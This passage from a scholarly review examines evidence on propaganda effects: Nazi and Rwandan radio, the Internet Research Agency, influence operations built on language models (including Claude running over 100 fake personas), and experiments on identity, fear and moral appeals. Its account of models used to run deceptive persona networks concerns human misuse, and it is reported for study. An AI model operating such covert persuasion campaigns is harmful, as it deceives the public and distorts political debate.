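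The Nazi share of the vote rose from 33.1 per cent in November 1932 to 43.9 per cent in March 1933. Radio cannot account for all of that rise, because in the same weeks the new government suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire, arrested Communists and let stormtroopers attack its opponents. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) therefore compared places with better and worse access to radio, using the position and power of the transmitters to predict where people could hear it.

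Support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio while the Weimar government was broadcasting news favourable to itself. After Hitler was appointed chancellor, the effect reversed, and radio helped the Nazis in the last competitive election. This reversal is the most persuasive part of the study, because if areas with good reception had merely been more modern, richer or more nationalist, the difference in Nazi support should not have changed direction within weeks of a change in who controlled the broadcasts.

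Radio then helped the party enrol members as it consolidated its dictatorship. Once the Nazis were established, their broadcasts led ordinary citizens in some places to commit more antisemitic acts and denounce more Jews. Adena and her co-authors found the largest effect where antisemitism had historically been high, in some towns as far back as the pogroms of the Black Death. The broadcasts reduced such acts where antisemitism had been low.

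Propaganda may work by activating a group boundary that people already recognise, which would fit Tajfel and Turner's condition that members must see the group as part of who they are. Neighbours and local officials in a town with a long history of antisemitism may also have rewarded a denunciation that would have brought disgrace elsewhere. People could then have learned from the broadcasts what they could get away with, without coming to hate Jews more. Records of denunciations do not show what the informers felt.

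Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) studied several hundred of Hitler's public appearances between 1927 and 1933, comparing how the vote changed in places near them and places further away. They found that the appearances had almost no effect on Nazi results, except perhaps a small one in the 1932 presidential run-off. Hitler's speeches competed with other parties' rallies and newspapers, whereas radio listeners in February 1933 had no rival broadcast to turn to. Many of the people who went to hear him presumably also supported him already.

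### RTLM and the hills of Rwanda

In Rwanda, the outcome was mass killing. The Hutu majority had ruled since independence in 1962, and Tutsis, the former ruling elite, made up about a tenth of the population. A rebel army led by Tutsi refugees invaded from Uganda in October 1990. The government and the rebels signed a peace agreement in August 1993, but in April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane and Hutu extremists seized power. By July, the army, militias and civilians had killed between 500,000 and a million people.

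Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which members of the extremist movement had set up in 1993, became the voice of the new government. Its presenters called Tutsis *inyenzi*, or cockroaches, and described killing them as self-defence. A content analysis by Kimani (2007) found that the most common inflammatory statements were reports of rebel atrocities, allegations that Tutsis in the region had joined the war or a conspiracy, and claims that the rebels wanted power over Hutus. The broadcasts appealed to Hutu identity and fear, and they made factual claims, many of them false, that villagers had little means of checking.

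Many people took the influence of the Rwandan station RTLM for granted. UN secretary-general Kofi Annan said in a 2004 speech, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, that Rwanda's hate media had "actively participated in the extermination campaign". The international tribunal for Rwanda convicted the station's founders. Neither the speech nor the verdict includes an estimate of how many fewer people would have taken part if RTLM had never broadcast.

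Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) set out to estimate that number in *Propaganda and Conflict*. Simply comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading, because the founders placed their main transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west, the political base of leading extremists. The north had fewer Tutsis to attack, and the rebels advanced from that direction and stopped the killing there sooner. Violence could therefore have been lower in villages near the transmitter even if the broadcasts were inciting it.

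Hills solve much of this problem. A radio signal weakens with distance, and weakens sharply when high ground is in the way. Two villages in the same commune (the administrative unit above the village) may be at the same altitude and equally far from the mast, yet a ridge several kilometres away may block the signal to only one of them. The extremists did not choose where the ridge is, and people's attitudes to Tutsis should not depend on it.

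Yanagizawa-Drott used software made for radio engineers to predict the signal in every 90-by-90-metre square of the country, then worked out what share of each village could receive RTLM. For the violence he used records from the *gacaca* courts, which Rwanda set up in 2001 to try the hundreds of thousands of people accused of taking part. He matched these data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages and estimated an equation of this form:

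log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of village with reception) + village controls + commune effect + error

The controls include the village's distance to the transmitter, its average altitude and how hilly it is. The commune effect absorbs whatever villages in the same commune have in common, such as a brutal mayor. This makes the comparison demanding, because communes alone account for 72 per cent of the variation in reception and β has to be estimated from what is left. He also tested whether the remaining variation in reception was correlated with other village characteristics from before the genocide, and found no significant relationship.

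An increase of one standard deviation in reception of RTLM, a radio station that incited genocide, raised the number of people prosecuted by 12 to 13 per cent. Another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect, so access to radio alone does not explain the result. RTLM appeared to have more influence where fewer people could read and where Tutsis were a smaller minority.

Radio also appeared to affect places it did not reach. More people joined militia violence in a village when more of the population in neighbouring villages had reception. These spillovers added an estimated 16,000 people to the militias' violence, and direct exposure added about 6,000. Together, they make up 29 per cent of the 77,000 people prosecuted for militia violence. The station also accounted for an estimated 29,000 people prosecuted for individual violence, about 7 per cent of that group. On these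 estimates, it accounted for about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 people prosecuted nationwide, or about 10 per cent.

#### The case against "radio machete"

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) that the station's reputation was exaggerated. He examined where people could hear RTLM, what it broadcast and when, and what convicted perpetrators said in interviews. Violence began early in some areas with poor reception, and many of the most inflammatory broadcasts came after much of the killing. Most of the men he interviewed said that local leaders and groups of neighbours had come to recruit them in person. Straus concluded that radio had a conditional effect. In his view, it "catalyzed some key actors" and coordinated elites (quoted in Yanagizawa-Drott), but was not a main cause of the genocide.

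The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. If RTLM was responsible for a tenth of participation, most participation had other causes. Yanagizawa-Drott's large spillovers would also make sense if the station persuaded a few local organisers who then went from village to village. Perpetrators are poor witnesses to such indirect influence, because a man whose neighbour fetched him might not know that the neighbour had been listening to RTLM.

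Later critics have objected that signal coverage doesn't show who listened. Nobody has data on how many people in each village listened to RTLM, and in the communes studied an average of only 34 per cent of households owned a radio. Villagers without reception might have listened at a bar in the next village, and some with good reception might have had no batteries. If such errors are random, they normally make the estimated effect too small. They matter more if they follow a pattern, for example if the ridges that block a signal also slow down a militia's trucks. Controls for altitude and distance to a main road reduce this worry, as does the null result for the other station, but only detailed data on who listened where could remove it.

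The court records are also imperfect because they count people whom villages later accused, and some villages may have accused people more readily than others. Yanagizawa-Drott repeated the analysis using a measure of violence from household surveys to guard against this.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, it does not show how much of the effect came from appeals to identity. Yanagizawa-Drott offers two explanations. One is that RTLM changed what people wanted, by dehumanising Tutsis and making hatred feel normal. The other is that it gave listeners accurate information about a terrible situation. The government would not punish killers, and they could seize Tutsi property. One perpetrator recalled that killing was "more productive than raising crops". Hutus who refused to take part might be killed as accomplices of the enemy, as thousands of moderates were. A man who did not hate his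 neighbours could have killed them out of fear after hearing this.

After the genocide, Rwanda's government used radio to play down ethnicity and promote a single national identity. Blouin and Mukand (2019), who also used differences in radio reception, found that this propaganda made ethnicity less salient and increased trust between ethnic groups.

### Comparing propaganda across countries

Researchers have found radio and television effects in several other countries, and the audience's existing loyalties matter in most of them. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues (2014) found that people in Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian public radio, which was meant for listeners in Serbia, voted more often for extreme Croatian nationalists. Those villages also had more anti-Serb graffiti. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018) found that Russian television raised the vote for pro-Russian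 parties in Ukraine in 2014, mainly by moving people who already leaned that way. It also pushed some opponents of Russia further away.

Researchers cannot yet say which kind of identity message worked best in these campaigns, for reasons Horz (2023) explains in *Identity Propaganda*. Most studies examine one source in one country at one time, and take the content as given. The existing cross-national measure, which Carter and Carter built from newspapers, concerns how governments portray their leaders and covers little of what citizens owe their group. Propagandists also adapt what they say to their audience, so a comparison of effects alone could not separate the influence of the message from that of the circumstances.

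Horz's own contribution is a mathematical model of that adaptation. A propagandist proposes an *identity norm*, a statement of how much a good member of the group should do. A citizen accepts the norm or keeps his old one, then decides how much effort to make for the cause. If he cares about living up to his identity, he chooses

effort = (Δ + α × norm) / (α + c)

where Δ is what he personally stands to gain if the cause succeeds, c is how costly effort is for him, and α is how much it bothers him to fall short of the norm (or to exceed it). Without any concern for identity, he would choose Δ/c.

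The norm that suits him best is also Δ/c, because duty and self-interest then require the same action. He will accept a new norm as long as it is no further from this ideal than his old one. The propagandist wants as much effort as possible, so if the old norm is below the ideal, she proposes one equally far above it, at 2Δ/c minus the old norm.

With the values from one of Horz's charts (Δ = 1, α = 0.3, c = 2 and an old norm of 0.25), the ideal effort is 0.5 and the propagandist can ask for 0.75, three times the old norm. The citizen's effort rises only from 0.47 to 0.53, because he still cares about the burden of effort. Extreme language is therefore a poor guide to how much people will do.

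According to the model, the propagandist's demands become more extreme when people have more to gain, when action is easier for them, and when the old norm was undemanding. A citizen whose material interests conflict with the propagandist's will not accept a more demanding norm unless the propagandist can reward or punish him. That would explain why regimes such as Nazi Germany combined heavy propaganda with heavy repression, and it fits RTLM's mixture of threats, promises of impunity and appeals to ethnic duty. Horz also shows that a second propagandist with opposing interests can move the norm back to the citizen's own ideal. This is at least compatible with the weak effect of Hitler's speeches while he still had competitors.

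These fits were made after the fact, and a model with several unmeasured quantities can fit many histories. Nobody has measured Δ, c or the old norm in a Rwandan village, and Horz acknowledges that they are hard to measure. In the basic version of the model, he also assumes that the citizen's group has only one propagandist, which suits a dictatorship's radio much better than social media.

### The Internet Research Agency

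The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 presidential election. Its Facebook pages, such as Blacktivist, Heart of Texas, United Muslims of America and Army of Jesus, each addressed one group, often with pride or humour first and grievance later. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the Agency targeted African Americans more than any other group.

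In May 2016 the Agency used two of these pages to call opposing demonstrations at the same Islamic centre in Houston on the same day. Heart of Texas promoted a protest against the "Islamization" of the state, and United Muslims of America promoted a rally to defend Islamic knowledge. The Agency's operators, working from thousands of miles away, spent roughly $200 on advertising, and a few dozen people turned up across the two sides.

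Facebook told Congress that as many as 126 million people might have been shown something from the Agency's pages over about two years. That figure counts anyone who had at least one post on a screen, including people who scrolled past it. The company also said these posts made up about one in every 23,000 items in people's news feeds.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They had surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts that accounts they followed had put in their timelines. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. The most exposed users tended to be strong Republicans, who had little room to move further towards Trump, and everyone saw far more posts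 from ordinary news media and politicians than from the Agency.

Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar result with 1,239 Twitter users surveyed in late 2017. People who interacted with the Agency's accounts did not change on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. They were already unusually interested in politics and firmly partisan.

Neither study shows that the effect was zero. As a rough guide, a comparison of 750 exposed with 750 unexposed people has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way on a yes-or-no question. Asking the same people twice, as Eady and colleagues did, narrows that margin. But Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one point each, and no survey of this size could detect an effect that small. Being unable to rule out a decisive effect is not evidence that there was one. The Twitter studies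 also leave out Facebook and Instagram, where the identity pages had most of their audience, and the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats, which shaped weeks of news coverage.

The better-supported conclusion is that posts scattered through a crowded feed, and seen mostly by people who already agreed with them, did not shift opinion much. The contrast with RTLM has many possible causes. For example, Twitter users had other sources of news and did not risk being killed if they failed to retweet.

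### Influence operations that use language models

The Agency needed hundreds of employees who could pass as Texans or Black activists. A language model can write as either at almost no cost, and since 2024 the companies that develop these models have reported on customers who used them this way.

OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, described five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate them and correct their grammar. OpenAI rated none of the operations above two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (activity that stays on one platform and within the operator's own accounts) to six (activity that brings about a policy response or calls for violence).

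In August 2024 the company banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2035. The operation ran websites that posed as progressive and conservative American news outlets, and social media accounts for invented people with matching views. Its operators wrote about Gaza, the US election, the rights of Latinos and Scottish independence, and mixed in posts about fashion and beauty, apparently to make the accounts look like they belonged to real people. Most of the posts got few or no likes or shares. The approach resembles the Agency's, which also established an identity first and then added politics.

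Anthropic described a more automated case in April 2025. An "influence-as-a-service" business had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 social media personas for several clients. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share, based on the persona's political leanings. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seemed to prefer long relationships to brief attention, so the number of viral posts may be a poor measure of their success.

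Researchers at Clemson University found a domestic example during the 2024 campaign, in which at least 686 accounts on X used language models to write replies supporting Trump and Republican candidates. The researchers compared the accounts to yard signs, which show passers-by how many neighbours support a side but give no reasons to join it. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis would have called this the "bandwagon" technique.

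#### A propaganda site before and after

These reports contain little about whether using a model made an operation more effective. Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson addressed that question in *Generative propaganda* (2025) by studying DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site had copied articles from elsewhere until September 2023, when its operators began to rewrite them with an OpenAI model, so the researchers could compare the site before and after the change.

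After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Survey participants found the articles written with AI about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The operators, not the researchers, chose when to start using AI, so other things may have changed at the site in the same months. The participants also read articles the researchers gave them, so the survey doesn't show how many Americans found the site on their own.

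In 2024 the security company Recorded Future found articles on a related network in which the operators had forgotten to delete their instructions to the language model. In one, the operator had told the model to take a conservative line against President Macron's liberal policies and to side with working-class French citizens. This is direct evidence that the operator meant to appeal to a particular group and blame a particular opponent, but one article can't show what share of the network's output used such appeals.

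DCWeekly's most successful story falsely claimed that associates of President Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid money. Some members of the US Congress repeated it. Journalists disproved this factual claim by contacting the brokers, who were still trying to sell the yachts. The story's success had little to do with the site's style. It spread because prominent people passed it on after operators planted it first on an obscure video channel and then on a site that looked like news.

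#### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Later cases involve more planning. In June 2025, OpenAI reported on an operation of likely Chinese origin that generated posts on both sides of divisive American issues. It also reported the return of Storm-2035, whose personas now included supporters of Irish reunification. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that describe a system for profiling individuals and writing posts tailored to them. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted to offer its clients, but they do not show that the posts persuaded anybody.

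In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but he later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

This points to a bias in the whole record. A developer sees only what its own customers type, and finds the careless ones more easily. It also has reasons to report that it caught an operation before anyone paid attention. Low engagement is good evidence about the published cases but weaker evidence about operations that nobody has found. The reports also give examples of posts but do not count how many appealed to identity, so they cannot show whether operators who used models relied on such appeals more than the Agency's staff had.

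### Reach, attitudes, and votes or violence

People arguing about these campaigns often conflate how many people a message got to (its *reach*), how those people's attitudes changed, and what they then did, such as voting, denouncing a neighbour or killing.

Economists sometimes use the *persuasion rate* to relate a message's reach to its effect on behaviour, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) calculated it for a range of studies. Horz describes it as the percentage of people who changed their behaviour among those who received the message and did not already agree with it. In the flood wall vote, 56 per cent of the leaflet group and 52 per cent of the control group voted yes. This suggests that without the leaflet, 48 in every hundred people would have voted no or stayed at home. If everyone in the leaflet group read it, it converted 4 of those 48, a rate of about 8 per cent. If only half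 of them read it, the same result implies a rate of nearly 17 per cent. The persuasion rate for RTLM cannot be calculated, even with a perfect estimate of the violence, because nobody knows how many people listened.

Attitudes and behaviour can also change separately. Late in the 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency urged Black Americans to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate. Someone who took that advice might still have disliked Trump as much as before, in which case a survey of attitudes would have recorded no effect. In Germany, attitudes outlasted the Nazi regime's power to act on them. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that, in surveys from 1996 and 2006, Germans who had gone through school under the Nazis were still markedly more antisemitic than older and younger Germans, half a century after the regime fell.

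## How much do identity and emotional appeals move people in experiments?

In the natural experiments with radio, researchers could not separate the effect of a station's appeals to identity from the effect of the threats and false reports it also broadcast. In a survey experiment they can, because they write the message and can change one line at a time. The drawback is that most participants read one message from a stranger, on a screen, and answer within a minute or so.

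### Candidates who promise to represent a group

Dassonneville, Stubager and Thau (2025), in *How group appeals shape candidate support*, studied one of the most common identity appeals in politics, a candidate's promise to stand up for a group. In January 2021 they surveyed 1,500 British adults. Everyone read about an invented candidate, David or Susan Smith, standing for Labour or the Conservatives. A control group read nothing else. Each of four other groups also read that the candidate wanted politicians to pay more attention to either workers, people in rural areas and small towns, people without degrees, or the young, and less to an opposing group such as businesses. The candidate named no policy. Participants then rated the candidate from 0 to 10.

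Working-class participants who read the appeal rated the workers' champion 1.61 points higher than the control group did, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. Researchers call an effect measured in standard deviations *d*, and use it to compare studies that used different scales. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.70 means that the average reader of the appeal gave a higher rating than about 76 per cent of the control group.

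People who did not call themselves working class also liked the candidate more, by 0.39 standard deviations. The appeals to rural people and non-graduates made those groups like the candidate more without putting off anyone else. The appeal to young people failed because it did not raise the candidate's ratings among people under 35 and lowered them among older people, especially those over 65.

A second survey, of 3,200 people in June 2022, dropped the opposing group and tested appeals to women, the elderly and ethnic minorities as well as to workers, rural people and non-graduates. All six raised ratings within the group addressed, by between 0.8 and 1.8 points. This is how much an appeal changed the rating on average, and how the change varied with what people had said earlier in the survey:

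| | Members of the group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Own identity "not important at all" | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Own identity "very important" | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Group seen as least deserving | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Group seen as most deserving | +2.4 | +2.0 |

Social identity theory predicts that people who care most about a group should respond most to an appeal to it. Members who cared more about the group responded slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Believing that the group's members had worse lives than they deserved mattered far more. People who believed this rewarded the candidate, whether or not they belonged to the group. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the people who held them could explain this, but the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how much people liked each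 group.

These results suggest that the appeal depends less on identity than its wording implies. A retired banker who likes a candidate more for championing farm workers is not responding as a member of that group, and he may be judging what is fair. A promise to represent everybody also raised ratings substantially, regardless of group. The part of the effect that depends on membership is therefore probably closer to 0.6 points, the gap between the two columns, than to 1.2.

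The effects are also large partly because the control group knew only the candidate's party. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 real political advertisements on about 34,000 Americans and found that an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

Identity appeals have done worse at changing views on policy. *Social Identity and Special Interests* (Munroe, 2021) tested fictional advertisements about gun policy with varying numbers of references to in-groups and out-groups. The references did not change participants' policy preferences or their intention to take part in politics. One possible reason is that rural voters can learn something useful about a candidate from a promise to represent rural people, but a gun owner learns nothing new about guns from being reminded that he is one.

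### Party leaders against arguments

Cohen found that a party's endorsement could outweigh the content of a welfare policy, but he tested small groups of students. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) compared the influence of leaders and arguments in a much larger study. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, they asked more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters about five policy issues each, from a set of 24. On each issue, people saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of those voters also learned that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

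The "both" condition tests whether loyalty stops people from taking in the argument or whether they weigh it separately from Trump's position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for waterboarding averages 50 out of 100 among people who see neither message, 58 among those who see only Trump's position and 46 among those who see only the argument. If loyalty stops people from taking in the argument, support among those who see both should stay near 58. If people weigh the two separately, the argument should still lower support by 4 points, to 54.

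The results fitted the second pattern. Leaders' positions influenced attitudes, often more than the arguments did, but people responded to the arguments about as much when they knew their leader disagreed. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) independently repeated the analysis and found that the results held up.

Someone who shares a leader's general outlook can reasonably treat the leader's position as evidence, so people may follow a leader for reasons other than loyalty. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, played people speeches about immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, or recordings of an actor delivering the same content. Hearing the president instead of the actor made the message more persuasive only when he told members of his own party something they did not expect from him.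 If loyalty alone explained this effect, hearing him should also have made his familiar messages more persuasive, although people may already have absorbed those.

An unexpected message from a leader might also change behaviour. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) describes a field trial in which researchers spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump speaking about the COVID-19 vaccine. Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 per treated county, or about 104,000 in total, which would put the cost of each at less than a dollar. However, the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in ten if the video had no effect.

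### Moral reframing

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position using moral values the audience already holds. In a traditionally minded town, the flood wall leaflet might read, "Our grandparents built this wall. Honour their work." Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2013) noticed that American environmental campaigns mostly talked about preventing harm, a concern that liberals stress more than conservatives do. They instead wrote a message that appealed to purity by describing pollution as contamination. Conservatives who read it expressed environmental attitudes close to those of liberals.

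Feinberg and Willer (2015) extended the idea to other issues. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. People rarely appeal to the other side's values unprompted. Only 9 per cent of liberals did so when asked to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and only 8 per cent of conservatives did so when arguing to liberals for English as the official language.

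Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Robb Willer (2023) later ran two experiments with 4,138 people in total. In both, a presidential candidate defended left-wing economic policies by appealing either to equality and social justice or to patriotism, family and respect for tradition. Conservatives supported him more when he appealed to the traditional values, and so did moderates, which surprised the researchers.

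These messages may persuade for reasons other than the moral values they invoke. The purity message also arouses disgust, which makes it an emotional appeal, and the message about patriotic couples places them in the reader's in-group. Moral language can also signal whose side the speaker is on. An experiment that compares two whole messages cannot show which of these differences mattered, and all of these experiments measure what people say just after reading.

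### Deep canvassing

*Deep canvassing* is a long, non-judgemental conversation in which a canvasser and a voter exchange personal stories. The canvasser might ask the voter about a time when others treated him as different, then describe a similar experience of her own or of someone she knows. The method targets how people see an out-group and relies little on checkable facts, though it is not an identity appeal in the usual sense.

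While planning to build on a published canvassing study, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found irregularities in its data, and the journal *Science* retracted the study in 2015. They then ran an experiment in Miami with 501 voters who answered the door. Half talked for about ten minutes about transgender people, and the other half talked about recycling. Voters in the first group felt more warmly towards transgender people, and the difference was still there three months later (Broockman and Kalla, 2016).

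Kalla and Broockman (2020) then tested which part of the conversation mattered, in three experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers gave arguments for including unauthorised immigrants, while others gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories. Arguments alone had no effect, but arguments with stories reduced exclusionary attitudes for at least four months (d = 0.08). The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, produced effects of 0.08 and 0.04.

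An effect of d = 0.08 moves the average person only from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 53rd. A sentence about workers had an effect about nine times as large (d = 0.70) on impressions of an invented candidate, but this comparison exaggerates the sentence's advantage. Kalla and Broockman measured views that people had held for years, months after a conversation, while Dassonneville and her co-authors measured a first impression seconds after creating it.

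The failure of the arguments also seems to conflict with the finding that partisans respond to arguments. Differences in topic and setting may explain this. A voter who has never thought much about tariffs can change his mind easily, but when a stranger on the doorstep argues with him about immigrants, she may seem to be accusing him of prejudice. Listening to the voter's story first could remove that threat.

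### Fear, with and without a remedy

Psychologists have studied fear more than any other emotional appeal. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. In each sample, some participants saw a more frightening message than others did. The more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average d of 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

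More frightening messages were not always more persuasive. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison between moderately and highly frightening messages, the difference in persuasion was −0.05, with a wide margin of error. Frightening people a little more when they are already worried may achieve nothing, but this is too few samples to be sure.

Adding an *efficacy statement*, which tells people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work, made a bigger difference. Messages with one had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. The usual explanation is that a frightened person has to deal with both the danger and the fear. If she sees a way to deal with the danger, she may take it, which also relieves the fear. If she doesn't, she can still relieve the fear by looking away or deciding that the writer exaggerates. Witte and Allen (2000),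 in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, also found evidence of both responses, and that strong fear changed behaviour most when people believed they could act effectively. On this account, "If this fails, a child will drown" should work better when paired with "The repair takes six weeks, and the same design has held upstream for thirty years."

The averages of 0.43 and 0.21 come mostly from different studies, which also differ in topic and audience. Some individual experiments show the pattern clearly, such as Wong and Cappella's 2009 study of smokers, in which a threatening message had no effect when paired with advice that gave little reassurance about quitting (−0.01) and a large effect when the advice gave a lot (0.81). But in a 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, with only 40 people per comparison, the frightening message had a very large effect when it offered no remedy (1.42) and none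 when it told people they were capable of acting (−0.11). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over fear appeals, in which critics argue that fear provokes defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. Much of the evidence also concerns what people say they will do rather than what they actually do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear improved attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study fear made no difference.

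More than 200 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum's collection concern health, which is its main limitation as evidence about political persuasion. The threat was a disease or a car crash, and the remedy was usually something the individual could do. A campaigner who warns of an out-group offers voting as a remedy, but an individual voter has far less control over whether it works. In 1965 Powell came closer to the political case by varying whether a threat was to the listener, the listener's family or the nation. The estimated effects were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01, respectively. Each came from fewer than 30 people and is too imprecise to support any conclusion.

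### What people share

Emotional and group language may also help a message to spread. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted *moral-emotional* words, such as "hate", which appear in both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, a pattern they called *moral contagion*. The increases multiply, so three such words would be associated with about 73 per cent more retweets than none.

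Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) doubted that this kind of correlation meant much. They invented "XYZ contagion", the absurd theory that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z, and tested it in the same way. The letters predicted more sharing in four of six collections of tweets, including those about COVID-19 and the 2016 election, as Bownds (2022) reports in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*. The moral contagion model performed no better than XYZ contagion in their tests. Longer tweets contain more letters of every kind and more moral words, and they may get more retweets for unrelated reasons.

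Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) have since responded with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the original study on a new sample, with the analysis specified in advance, and found a 15 per cent increase per word. When they combined all the available studies, the increase was 12 per cent. A preprint of the paper gives the total as 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations.

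This makes a fluke unlikely, but it only partly answers Burton's objection, because a misleading correlation can also appear in study after study. Experiments answer the objection better. In five experiments with 2,498 people in total, Brady and Van Bavel found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. This is good reason to think that the words have a causal effect, though the experiments measured intentions to share, and the size of the effect on real sharing is still uncertain.

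References to the other side may affect sharing more than moral language does. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each word referring to the political out-group was associated with 67 per cent higher odds of a post being shared. On average, this association was nearly seven times as strong as that for moral-emotional words. Out-group words also predicted Facebook's "angry" reaction, while in-group words predicted "love". These are also correlations, so Burton's warning applies. For example, members of Congress may attack their opponents most on days when politics is already attracting attention.

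### Why a popular message may persuade few people

Sharing a post doesn't show that it persuaded someone, because people can share a post that they already agree with. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* explains moral contagion partly by people's desire to reinforce their group identity through sharing. The followers who see these posts often belong to the same group, so few of them need persuading.

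In a hypothetical example, an angry post reaches 10,000 people, 95 per cent of whom already agree with it. If it persuades 4 per cent of the other 500, it gains 20 supporters. A duller post reaches only 2,000 people, but only half of them already agree, so it gains 40 supporters at the same rate.

People may also share a message that hardly changes their own views. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A text meant to arouse negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 per cent. A different approach raised belief in climate change the most, but by only about 2 per cent. The emotional text also reduced the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees.

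Popular messages can still do harm when they don't change anyone's mind about an issue, by changing what people believe about each other. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that people saw more outrage in posts than was there, especially if they used social media a lot to learn about politics. In experiments, this mistake led people to think that groups were more hostile and more extreme.

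### Repetition, real ties and the cost of leaving a group

Campaigns repeat themselves for months, while most experiments deliver a message once. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, found that about half the effect of a party cue remained after three days. If a campaign repeated the cue every three days, and each repeat added as much as the first, the effect would approach twice its original size:

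1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Repeated appeals may lose force, however. *Normalizing* (Lewis, 2025) summarises work by Daniel Effron and William Brady in which repeated news of the same wrongdoing dulled people's emotional response to it. If each repeat added only 80 per cent as much as the one before, the total effect would peak at 1.3 times the original on the second exposure and then decline. The few studies of repeated fear appeals in Tannenbaum's collection are too small to show whether such appeals weaken with repetition. In one, the effect fell from 0.22 with one exposure to 0.06 with two and −0.10 with three, but each figure comes from 30 people or fewer.

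Survey experiments also test appeals to belonging without a real group present. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer (2008) used people's actual neighbours in an experiment with about 180,000 households in Michigan. Before a primary election, they sent some households a letter listing which of their neighbours had voted in the past and promising to send everyone an updated list afterwards. Turnout was 37.8 per cent in these households, 31.5 per cent in those that got a letter appealing only to civic duty, and 29.7 per cent in those that got no letter. The threat of exposure to neighbours thus raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, and the appeal to civic duty alone by about 2. The letter asked people only to vote, a duty most of them presumably already accepted, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether such pressure can change an attitude.

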